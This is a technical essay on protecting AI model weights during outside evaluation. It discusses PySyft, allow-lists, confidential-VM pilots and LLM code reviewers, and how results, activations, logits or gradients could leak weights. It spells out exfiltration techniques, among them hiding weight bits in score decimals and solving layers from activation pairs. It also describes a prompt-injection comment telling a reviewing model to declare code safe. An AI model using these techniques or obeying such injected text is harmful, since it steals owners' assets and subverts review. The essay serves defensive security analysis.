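### When approval is the only barrier

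GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (May 2026) reported how PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 handled approved code. A low-privileged user could submit a Python function, and PySyft did not itself check it for dangerous operations such as opening files or running commands. Once somebody approved the function, the server ran it inside its own process with Python's `exec` and `eval`, without proper isolation.

The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which seems too high. That score is for an attack that needs no account and no action by anyone else, but here a reviewer has to approve the malicious code first. Running approved code is also what PySyft is for. Still, if one reviewer approves malicious code by mistake, the flaw gives that code control of the whole server. It could read every asset there, and could probably tamper with the log or approve other code itself.

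GitLab listed no fix at the time. Google DeepMind's pilot used PySyft 0.10, which is outside the affected range, but that alone does not show that newer versions isolate approved code. A model owner should check for this isolation before using PySyft with secret weights, and should run approved code in a container without network access either way.

Reviewers also need to know exactly which code they are approving. In the 2024 procedure, researchers could import any third-party package. A short script may therefore bring in thousands of lines that nobody has read, and a package installed by name can change between the review and the run. The owner can prevent such changes by fixing the exact version and hash of every package. A simple scan can reject functions that load more code while the program runs, but a leak hidden in ordinary arithmetic is much harder to spot.

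### Hidden code and the allow-list

Someone has to read the researcher's code to approve it, and the researcher may not want the model owner to read it. According to Beers and Toner, the AI company in the 2024 trial could see the evaluator's code, though not its data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods for outside evaluation protect the evaluator's privacy particularly poorly. The model owner may want to hide its inference code too.

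OpenMined addresses this with a companion library called syft-restrict. It relies on even a secret program being made of steps that are not secret. A proprietary model is essentially a long series of calls to public PyTorch or JAX functions, such as those that add or multiply arrays. Each party can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code if syft-restrict confirms that those parts call only functions on an allow-list. Trask and colleagues reason that if no function on the list can send data out of the machine, or write it somewhere from which it would leave, the hidden code cannot do so either.

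That argument covers network connections and files, but it overlooks the approved result. Suppose a researcher's hidden code has access to the weights and returns one score per prompt:

1. The code calculates a score of 0.417, rounded to three decimal places.
2. It picks one weight, stored in 16 bits, and reads those bits as a whole number between 0 and 65,535, for example 23,614.
3. It divides that number by a billion and adds it to the score, which becomes 0.417023614.
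4. The researcher receives the score, rounds it to 0.417, subtracts, and multiplies the remainder by a billion to get 23,614 back.

Code can hide a model weight in the decimal places of a score using only basic array operations, which any useful allow-list would permit, and a score with nine decimal places looks normal. Ten thousand scores would carry ten thousand weights. Copying a whole large model this way would take millions of such runs, but a study that returns activations has far more room for hidden data. An allow-list that blocks network calls therefore does not stop weights from leaving in an approved result, and preventing this requires limits on the result itself.

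The same list works better for the model owner's hidden code, because the researcher receives the result. If the inference code hid the researcher's prompts in that result, it would only return them to the person who wrote them. Blocking the other ways data could leave is therefore nearly enough, provided the model owner does not also receive a copy of the result. Researcher code, by contrast, writes a result that goes to the person who might want to steal the weights.

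Trask and colleagues partly allow for this difference. They call for a researcher's hidden code to use functions that make no network calls and also leak no intellectual property. But functions such as addition and rounding, which leak nothing on their own, can leak it when code combines them, and a list of individual functions cannot rule out a combination.

The owner could instead restrict the data that hidden code can use. If the code receives a copy of some activations and cannot reach the weights, the same operations can only rearrange activations. But such code does not have to run next to the model.

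### Python's abandoned restricted mode

Python once had its own way to run untrusted code in the same process as trusted code. Python Wiki's *RestrictedExecution* lists its two modules, `rexec` for running a program in a restricted environment and `Bastion` for limiting access to an object. According to Python's documentation of the design, a trusted supervisor created a "padded cell" for the untrusted code, which could reach sensitive resources only through interfaces the supervisor provided. The developers preferred the name "restricted execution" to "safe-Python" because true safety was hard to define.

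Python's developers disabled the `rexec` and `Bastion` modules, which were meant to restrict untrusted code, in Python 2.3, released in 2003, because of known security holes they could not readily fix. They later removed both modules. Restricting Python code is difficult because its objects link to one another. Every object has a link to its class, and every class has a link to the basic class `object`, which can list the classes derived from it in the running program. Code that starts with only an empty list can follow these links to a class that opens files or starts other programs. The supervisor would have to find and block every such route, and each new language feature can add more.

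syft-restrict has an easier task than `rexec` had. It examines the code at submission instead of trying to contain a running program, so it can reject anything unfamiliar. Hidden model code also needs only a small part of Python. A checker that refused all links between objects, along with every function not on the list, would block the route just described.

Checking source code against a list of approved functions leaves two problems. The source code shows only a function's name, and what that name refers to isn't settled until the Python program runs. If the list includes a method called `add`, the checker has to verify that the object is a PyTorch array and that nobody has given another object a method with the same name. The person who writes the list also has to know what each function can do. For example, PyTorch's `torch.from_file` looks like an ordinary way to create an array, but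 it reads from a file on disk, and with one setting changed it also writes to that file. A short list could work if somebody has examined every function on it, but it would need testing by people who try to get around it.

### GPT-2 and five rows of data

The 2024 trial involved OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions, in place of secret test material. Each organization stored its assets on its own small cluster of servers. The computation ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a confidential container with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

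Both parties approved all of the code without seeing each other's real assets, and only the researcher who started the run received the result. Participants found the process too technical. They asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

Beers and Toner concluded that scaling this up to the largest models would take significant engineering, but they were too optimistic in saying that the foundational research problems were solved. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues themselves listed two open research problems: hiding the model's architecture from the researcher, and stopping large GPU clusters from leaking information through the timing of their communication. Hidden researcher code was also still in development.

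### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller Gemini models, with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

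The pilot ran on Google Cloud, in a confidential VM with an Intel processor and one 80 GB H100. Google's own model server held the weights and accepted requests through local sockets. The evaluators only had to send it prompts, much as they would through an ordinary API, so they didn't need to run code in the server's process. This works for a benchmark, but we can learn little from the pilot about code that has to read or change the model's internals.

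One of the gaps that Trask and colleagues report is that some code could be neither inspected nor checked against a list. They had hoped to run the model using only functions from open-source libraries, so that syft-restrict could check the hidden parts of Google's code, but replacing Google's proprietary functions was too much work for the project. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted the set-up.

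The guest operating system, part of Google's Confidential Space product, has public source code and a build process that outsiders have validated. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and confirm that the result matches Google's. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report.

In the pilot with AVERI and Singapore AISI, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the guest system and ran the attestation service. This put the two organizations' prompts at risk, since they were supposed to stay hidden from Google, but not the weights, which Google already owned. Trask and colleagues base their general privacy claim on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer having little reason to collude against the user. In this pilot, however, Google could have issued a false statement through its attestation service without the chip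 manufacturer's help.

The announcement by Isaac and colleagues mentions none of these gaps. It says the parties can verify the privacy of both sides cryptographically, which is a stronger claim than the technical paper supports. The arrangement still protects well against accidents. Test prompts often end up in training data by mistake, but these never passed through Google's usual API and its logs.

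### Aggregate scores or full answers

The paper's diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, after which the parties shut the machine down. This does not match the description of the experiment, in which AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the outputs, and AVERI's staff judged the outputs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is consistent with the description, because it lists the responses among the things Google could not see.

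The individual answers therefore almost certainly left the confidential VM. That is reasonable for a safety test, because people often have to read an answer to decide whether it is harmful. It also posed little danger to the weights, since any paying API user also gets text from the model. But it means the pilot did not test whether releasing only totals is practical.

The difference would matter much more if the researcher's code were hidden. A thousand answers of 500 words each come to about 3 megabytes of text, while pass rates for ten categories take up less than 100 bytes. Hostile code that could alter the answers would have tens of thousands of times as much space to hide stolen data as it would in the pass rates.

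Neither pilot tested hostile researcher code, as far as the published accounts show. In the 2024 pilot, the parties wrote harmless code together and put nothing secret at risk. In the 2026 pilot, two cooperative evaluators sent prompts to a model server. The pilots show that organizations can agree on a computation and run it in a confidential VM, which was the stated aim in 2024, but they provide no evidence that reviewers or syft-restrict would catch an attempt to steal weights.

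Such a test would be fairly cheap. The model owner could fill a copy of a model with random weights and ask a team of attackers to submit code that smuggles some of them out. The team would know the approval rules, and the reviewers would know that some submissions were hostile. Afterward, the owner could count exactly how many weights had leaked, and no real model would have been at risk.

### A regulator as the reader

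A third party could read the researcher's code in the model owner's place. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which an auditor agrees on the test code and data with a regulator and does not show them to the model owner. An audit works like this:

1. A protected machine starts from a public image and proves its identity through attestation.
2. The model owner uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data.
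3. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the test or the model cannot interfere with the software around it.
4. The test produces a single aggregated result.
5. The machine signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes it in a public log.

A user of the model can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that the auditor tested.

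This design relies less on code review than PySyft does, because it adds a sandbox and allows only one result per audit. The model owner still has to trust the regulator to notice test code that hides weights in that result, and a malicious auditor could steal the weights gradually over many audits. Schnabl and colleagues evaluated the system with ordinary benchmarks, not with hostile test code.

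The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected virtual machines, which had no GPU. It used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and was compared with three unprotected set-ups. The set-up with a GPU used 16 bits per weight.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
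| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary machine with an L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their system costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure is correct, but the second compares the ordinary four-core machine with the GPU. At their prices, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. They expect a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build one. Most of the prototype's cost came from the lack of a GPU, so we can infer little from these figures about an H100 in confidential mode.

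Compression also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU. The system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor who tests the compressed model may therefore miss abilities that the full model has.

| | OpenMined, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | *Attestable Audits* |
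|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret | Llama 3.1 8B, public |
| Test material | Five rows of public data | Secret prompts | Public benchmarks |
| Protected hardware | AMD processor, one H100 | Intel processor, one H100 | AWS Nitro, no GPU |
| Who approves the test code | Both parties | Both parties, with some of Google's code unchecked | Auditor and regulator |
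| What leaves the machine | Result, to the researcher | Individual answers, to AVERI in its test | One aggregated result, to a public log |

### A language model as the reader

If the researcher will not show the code to any person, a language model could read it inside the confidential VM and output only its verdict. Rowstron (2026) built a system of this kind for checking private codebases, described in *Agentic Witnessing*.

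In this system, the owner of the private code lets the reviewing model list, read and search the code files. The other party sends questions to the reviewing model and never sees the code. If the system were used to approve a researcher's program, the researcher would supply the files, and the owner of the protected weights would ask the reviewing model, for example, whether any value derived from those weights reaches the output.

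The reviewing model can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter outside the model blocks everything else. Each answer carries at most two bits (log₂ 4), so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits about the private code, which protects the researcher's methods well. The model and the code's owner also sign a running record of every file the model reads and every answer it gives.

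Rowstron tried the system on 21 published research papers and their code. The reviewing model detected the mismatch in all 21 cases when it was given the wrong paper for a codebase. It was less consistent on harder questions, such as whether the code was complete or implemented its cryptography correctly. Swapping the paper should not have affected the answers to three such questions, because the code was the same, but 18 of the 63 answers changed (about 29%). Rowstron gives the share as under 20%, which seems to count all five questions. Finding a hidden leak of weights is more like checking cryptography than matching code to a paper.

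The code can also contain instructions for the reviewing model, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors and answer that the program is safe. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot prevent this attack, called prompt injection, because the model has to read the files to review them. The signed record is meant to deter such attacks by preserving proof of the attempt for a later legal dispute. That may be enough when the worst outcome is a false certificate, but such proof cannot undo the copying of a model's weights.

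The owner can make prompt injection harder by removing comments, replacing string literals with placeholders and renaming all variables before the reviewing model reads the code. This would not stop an attacker who disguised the leak as a rounding step instead of writing instructions to the model. If the reviewing model is publicly available, the attacker can test the disguised code on a private copy and revise it until it passes every time. Keeping the reviewing model secret would prevent this, but then the researcher could not check what else it does with the code.

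Whether the code stays private depends on where the reviewing model runs. Rowstron's experiments sent the files to Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet and only emulated the protected machine. A researcher who wanted to hide code from Google could not use this setup to get it approved to run beside a Google model. A smaller model inside the confidential VM would keep the code private, but it would probably miss more leaks. In the experiments, each codebase took between 20 and 85 minutes to review, almost all of it spent waiting for the model.

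When the weights are secret, a reviewing model is safer as a second check than as the only one. If it returns "false" or "unsure" for a question about whether the code is safe, the owner of the weights can refuse the code or ask the researcher to show part of it to a trusted person. If it returns "true", the owner should still run the code without a network connection and limit what the result can contain.

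## What permitted results can reveal about the weights

The researcher still has to receive a result, however well the owner isolates the researcher's code. Hostile code can hide weights in that result, as in the earlier example of the altered score. Results from honest code can also reveal weights, because activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores a model gives every possible next token) all depend on the weights. Someone with enough of these values can calculate parts of the model.

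### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He listed ways the program could do this, including through files, messages to other programs, and changes in the computer's speed that another program can observe. Another is the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to receive and in which the program can encode private data. Lampson thought that a strict format could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. He proposed closing it completely by letting the customer determine the bill.

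In a research session, the model owner is the customer, the weights are the private data, and the researcher owns the program. But the researcher receives the result itself, which has to be much larger than a bill. Tens of bits are enough to report that a model passed a test, but not to train a probe. The model owner also can't determine the whole result in advance, because then there would be no research.

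Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close legitimate channels, such as the bill, with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels, such as changes in speed, would slow it unreasonably. For a model owner, the legitimate channel is also hard to close, because the researcher needs it to carry a lot of data.

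*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is a sandbox built for a similar situation, in which a company's program processes a user's secret data, such as health records. Ryoan pads or cuts every output to a size that depends only on the size of the input. The program processes each input only once, and Ryoan then erases everything the program derived from it.

A program can also send a signal by finishing early or late. If it can finish only at one of eight preset times, its timing leaks at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per input. A fixed running time would close this channel, but Hunt and colleagues left implementing it to future work.

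A model owner can copy several of these measures: fixed result sizes, fixed release times, and memory erasure between jobs. However, Ryoan, like Erebor, returns the result only to the secret's owner. It also relies on the program seeing each secret only once, whereas every research job uses the same weights. Hunt and colleagues warn that if a user keeps submitting the same input, a program with access to random numbers can leak one randomly chosen bit at a time until it has leaked all of it.

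### How many jobs a stolen copy would take

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle behind limits on egress: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The owner can therefore calculate how many jobs a thief would need:

jobs = *Pb* / (8*Cs*)

Here *P* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits the thief keeps for each weight, *C* is the maximum size of each result in bytes, and *s* is the share of each result that carries stolen data.

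A model with 744 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.1 in Pour Demain's test, takes up 744 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. If each job's results are capped at 100 megabytes and contain nothing but weights (*s* = 1), a full copy takes 7,440 jobs.

A thief who also wants the results to look normal can steal less data per job. Suppose the code hides data only in the lowest two bits of each 16-bit activation. In bfloat16, a number format common in AI, this changes a value by at most slightly more than 2%. The share *s* is then one eighth, and the full copy takes 59,520 jobs.

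Compression reduces the number further. Compression for everyday use has to keep models fast to run, but a thief can compress further by accepting a slow recovery afterward. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a small codebook, then trained the resulting model to restore its performance. The table applies their compression levels to the 744-billion-parameter model, with *s* = 1.

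| Bits per weight | Evidence that the model still works | Total size | Jobs at 100 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No further compression | 744 GB | 7,440 |
| 3.01 | Qwen2-7B scored 65.5% on MMLU, down from 70.5% | 280 GB | 2,800 |
| 1.52 | Qwen2-7B scored 48.5%, down from 70.5% | 141 GB | 1,414 |
| 1.15 | Qwen2-1.5B scored 54.9%, down from 56.5% | 107 GB | 1,070 |
| 0.1 | Small errors in the weights of Llama-3-70B, but no full test of the model | 9.3 GB | 93 |

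Brown and colleagues describe 1.15 bits per weight as 16-fold compression from 16-bit weights, but it is about 14-fold, or about sevenfold compared with one byte per weight. The smaller Qwen model received a billion tokens of recovery training and the larger one only 50 million, which may explain why the larger one lost more. Models with randomly initialized weights still performed at chance after the same training, so the stolen weights were necessary.

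Nobody knows whether a model with 744 billion parameters would compress as well. Larger models seemed easier to compress in the tests, but the evidence is the error in the weights rather than how well the models worked. The thief would also need enough computing power to train such a model. For planning, an owner should assume about a thousand jobs rather than 7,440, and should not rule out 93.

A thief may also want only part of the model. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, the thief needs only the difference between the two. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, which is true for someone who wants to run the whole model but not in this case. Suppose the difference is a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on four square matrices in each of 80 layers, all 8,192 wide. The adapter has about 84 million numbers, which fit in a single 100-megabyte job at one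 byte each.

### Calculating a layer from honest activations

A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give its output *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

Every pair of *x* and *y* gives one equation for each row of *W*. If the layer is *d* numbers wide, *d* independent pairs are enough to calculate every weight. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*,

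*W* = *YX*⁻¹

At a width of 8,192, the layer has about 67 million weights, or 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. The 8,192 inputs and their outputs also take up 134 megabytes each, for a total of 268. A document of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, could supply them all, and the data would fit in three jobs under the 100-megabyte cap. No reviewer would find anything wrong with the code, because it does only what the researcher said it would.

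In practice, the calculation is inexact because the server rounds activations to 16 bits. Activations from ordinary text also tend to concentrate in a limited number of directions, which magnifies the rounding errors. Collecting more pairs reduces these errors. If some directions never appear in the data, the thief cannot learn how *W* acts on them, but a copy that is wrong only in those directions would still work on similar text.

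Steering makes the calculation easier because it lets the researcher choose the input. If the interface can add a vector *v* with strength *α* directly before the layer and capture the output before and after (*y* and *y*′), then

(*y*′ − *y*) / *α* = *Wv*

When *v* has a one in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, the result is column *i* of *W*. The researcher needs only the 134 megabytes of outputs and one unsteered output for comparison. An owner who approves steering and activation capture separately should therefore also check what they reveal together.

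The simplest protection is to avoid returning both the input and the output of the same linear layer. vllm-lens captures only the residual stream, and between one layer's residual stream and the next the model applies attention, normalization and other nonlinear steps that can't be undone by inverting a matrix. A thief could still train a replacement for the whole block on the captured data, but this would take more work and give only an approximate copy. With this restriction, researchers can't study the individual components inside a block unless the owner adds a separate operation for them.

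The owner could also limit the number of pairs. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which describes a system for private use of cloud models, proves that fewer independent projections of *W* than its width leave infinitely many possible matrices. The thief then can't solve for *W* exactly, but may still know most of the layer. After 8,000 pairs at a width of 8,192, 192 directions are unknown, or about 2%. A limit of 800 pairs would leave about 90% unknown, but it would also prevent the earlier study of 10,000 prompts if that study needed both sides of a layer.

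### Logits and gradients

A language model's last step is usually a linear layer too. It multiplies the final activations *h* by a matrix *U* to get the logits *z*:

*z* = *Uh*

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each set of logits has 128,000 numbers, all computed from 8,192 activations. At most 8,192 sets can therefore be linearly independent, however many a researcher collects. Counting the independent sets reveals the model's width. The same data also determine *U*, except for an unknown 8,192-by-8,192 matrix that mixes its columns.

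Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in 2024. Except for that mixing, they recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. Charnock and colleagues cite the work to show that even log-probabilities, which are rescaled logits, can reveal a model's width.

OpenAI's interface returned only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so they could bring any token into that list. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. A research interface should likewise avoid offering both features without limits. Those limits would prevent researchers from comparing a model's complete predictions, for example before and after steering.

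Activation capture removes the remaining uncertainty about *U*, because a researcher who receives both *h* and *z* has input-output pairs for a linear layer and can solve for *U* directly. At 16 bits per weight, *U* is about 2.1 gigabytes, so returning the outputs alone takes 21 jobs at 100 megabytes each.

Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. For a linear layer, the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to the input is

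∂*L*/∂*x* = *W*ᵀ ∂*L*/∂*y*

If the researcher can define *L* as a single output number *yᵢ*, this gradient is row *i* of *W*. Repeating the request for all 8,192 outputs gives the whole layer.

The input gradients in Pour Demain's proposal are safer because they pass back through every layer and mix the effects of all the weights. An owner can preserve this protection by offering a fixed set of loss functions and returning gradients only at the model's input. Researchers then can't use methods that find the most important neurons from gradients at intermediate layers, unless the server computes the importance scores itself.

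Someone can also copy what a model does without recovering its weights, by training another model on its outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this as "Capability Reconstruction", a separate risk from model theft. Brown and colleagues note that copies trained using only query access usually perform much worse than the original. The egress calculation does not cover this risk, because a few gigabytes of well-chosen answers may be worth more to a competitor than the same amount of raw weights.

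### What a size cap allows

A cap works best when the research needs only small results. The table shows typical results for the earlier 80-layer example model, and how many results of each size would be enough to leak the weights of the 744-billion-parameter model.

| Result | Size | Jobs at 8 bits per weight | Jobs at 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pass rates | 100 bytes | 7.4 billion | 1.1 billion |
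| 10,000 scores of two bytes | 20 kilobytes | 37 million | 5.3 million |
| One layer's activations at the last token of 10,000 prompts | 164 megabytes | About 4,500 | About 650 |
| All 80 layers for a million tokens | 1.3 terabytes | 1 | 1 |

A cap on the size of results makes theft of the whole model impractical when the results are pass rates and scores. A complete activation export is larger than the weights, so any cap that permits the export also leaves room for a full copy of the weights. Researcher code that can read the weights should therefore never produce results of that size.

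The cap has to cover everything that leaves the confidential VM, including error messages, logs and file names, and it should apply to the compressed size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that text compresses far better than weights do, so an owner can set a tighter limit without blocking legitimate answers. Limiting compressed size helps less with activations, because their last digits look almost random and barely compress.

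### Averages, rounding and noise

The owner can return averages instead of individual values. If researcher code has access to the weights, trusted code must calculate the averages, because the researcher's code could output other data labeled as averages. The trusted code should also require a minimum number of prompts in each group and limit the overlap between groups. A researcher who gets the sum for 1,000 prompts and then for 999 of the same prompts can subtract the second sum from the first to recover the value for the omitted prompt.

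Averaging reduces egress, but it does not hide a linear layer. If *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average input and output over the same tokens, then

*ȳ* = *Wx̄*

An averaged pair gives as good an equation for *W* as a pair from a single token, so a thief needs 8,192 independent averages instead of 8,192 individual pairs. Averaging hinders researchers more than the thief, because researchers can no longer look at unusual prompts or train a probe on individual examples outside the machine.

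Rounding removes the decimal places that held a weight in the earlier example, but hostile code can still hide data in the remaining digits. A score from 0 to 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry almost 10 bits if the thief does not need the real score. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit. Coarse rounding can also hide a real finding. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would erase the drop from 24.5% to 18.6% in Apollo Research's o3 experiment.

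Random noise limits how much data each number can carry. If the noise is independent and bell-shaped, the most that a number can carry on average is

½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits

where *S* is the variance of the values and *N* is the variance of the noise. When the noise is a tenth as large as the values, *S*/*N* is 100 and each number can carry about 3.3 bits, compared with 16 bits without noise. Theft then takes about five times as many results. Lampson made the related point that codes can carry a message reliably through a noisy channel, however small the signal, as long as it is not zero.

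A researcher can reduce the noise the owner adds to answers tenfold by repeating a request 100 times and averaging the results. The owner can counter this by adding the same noise each time a request is repeated, though small changes to the prompt may get around it. The noise also forces honest researchers to collect more data to find weak effects, which uses up their egress budget faster.

### Why differential privacy does not fit

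Differential privacy is the best-known method of adding noise with a mathematical guarantee. It hides whether any one person's record is in a dataset. A procedure *A* meets the standard with parameter *ε* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of results *R*,

P(*A*(*D*) in *R*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*A*(*D*′) in *R*)

With a small *ε*, the result is almost equally likely with or without that person, so it reveals little about them. It can still be accurate about the group as a whole.

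If each weight is one record, the guarantee hides the exact value of a single weight among 67 million. A thief doesn't need exact values, because a rough copy of all the weights can work nearly as well as the original, as the compression tests showed. The guarantee also weakens as the number of records grows, from *ε* for one weight to *kε* for *k* weights, so it gives a whole layer almost no protection.

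The owner could instead treat the whole matrix as one record. The results would then have to be almost equally likely for any possible matrix, so the researcher would learn almost nothing about the model from them.

Differential privacy remains useful for hiding individual records, such as those of people in a model's training data. A model owner can also borrow its method of adding up privacy loss over successive queries. To measure what results reveal about the weights, though, the owner should count bits and independent equations.

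### Random projections

The owner can also shrink each set of activations with a random projection. The server multiplies *h*, which has 8,192 numbers, by a fixed random matrix *R* with 256 rows and returns *Rh*. This cuts each result from 16 kilobytes to 512 bytes. Distances between activations stay roughly the same, so many simple classifiers should still work, with some loss of accuracy.

There is some evidence that short projections keep useful information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses projected activations to check which model produced an answer. The method can detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from as few as two tokens.

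Projection also limits what honest pairs reveal. A researcher who knows a layer's inputs and sees only its projected outputs can learn *RW*, which has 256 rows, but not the 8,192 rows of *W*. The server has to use the same *R* for every job and every researcher. If it chose a new one each time, researchers could usually recover all 8,192 numbers in an activation vector from 32 projections of it.

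Projected activations no longer show individual neurons, and researchers cannot use existing tools that need all 8,192 activations. Steering can still work if the server converts a vector from the smaller space back to the model's original space. The server must project only activations that it computed itself, because hostile code that supplies the 8,192 numbers can choose them so that the 256 projected numbers contain stolen weights.

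### One budget for all jobs and accounts

A cap on each job's output gives little protection if a researcher can run thousands of jobs. At ten jobs a day, extracting the weights in 7,440 jobs takes about two years. With ten accounts running at that rate, it takes less than 11 weeks, or 11 days if the thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits each.

Brown and colleagues calculated how long a thief would need to steal a model's weights by hiding them in a public chatbot's answers, and how that time depends on the number of accounts. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 32-fold compression, and 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day. If a tenth of that text can carry hidden data, their formula gives about 188 days, compared with more than 100,000 years for a single account.

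The owner should therefore keep one running total for the model, covering every researcher and every version with similar weights. The total should include both bytes and the number of independent pairs released for each layer. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted for internet standards, lists accumulation and rollback among the open problems. A separate service should keep the total, because a confidential VM that stores its own could lose it through rollback, when someone restarts the machine from an old copy.

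Choosing the total export budget is difficult. Ten gigabytes is less than a tenth of the 107-gigabyte copy and allows only a hundred jobs that export 100 megabytes each. Yet it would be enough for the whole model if compression to 0.1 bits per weight worked. Researchers would also compete for a shared budget, since a project that exports many activations leaves less for the next. Anyone running the egress pipeline in the ICML 2026 proposal would have to make the same choice.

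Brown and colleagues tested a way to make weights from different sessions harder to combine. In their method, the owner regularly rotates some attention matrices, which changes the individual weights but not the model's behavior. They found that a thief can largely undo the rotations with a standard matrix calculation. They showed for one layer that recovering useful weights afterward takes little compute, but recovering a full model was much harder. The method may slow a thief down, but it does not replace a total budget.

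### Checking and recording results

A person can read ten pass rates before releasing them, but not the 50 million 16-bit numbers in a 100-megabyte file. Automated checks may not help much. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid short messages in activation files, and the detectors they tested did little better than guessing.

Recomputing the result is a stronger check. Rinberg and colleagues developed this method to catch a hacked server that hides weights in a chatbot's answers. A trusted second server runs the same model with the same prompt and random seed, and flags words that the model was unlikely to have produced. Small numerical differences between machines still leave some room for hidden data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, so theft would take more than 200 times as long.

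An owner could use the same method to check fixed operations such as activation capture, because trusted code can calculate what the server should have returned. Recomputing everything uses more GPU time, so the owner may check only a random sample. The method doesn't work for the researcher's own code, because if that code hides weights in its scores, running it again gives the same scores with the weights still hidden in them. Rinberg and colleagues similarly exclude cases in which a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behavior.

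Logging lets the owner investigate a leak but cannot stop one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a computing cluster's traffic for later checks and removes choices in the outgoing data that could carry a hidden message. For research results, the gateway could write every file in one fixed format, with the rows in a set order and no unused fields. The log would contain the researcher's results, so keeping them private from the owner would require a third party to hold the log or its key.

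The owner can also put a different watermark in the weights for each research session. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit label across one layer in a tenth of a second and could still read it after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If the watermark survived, it would show which session a stolen copy came from. It should have little effect on the research. Like the other controls on results, it does not close side channels.
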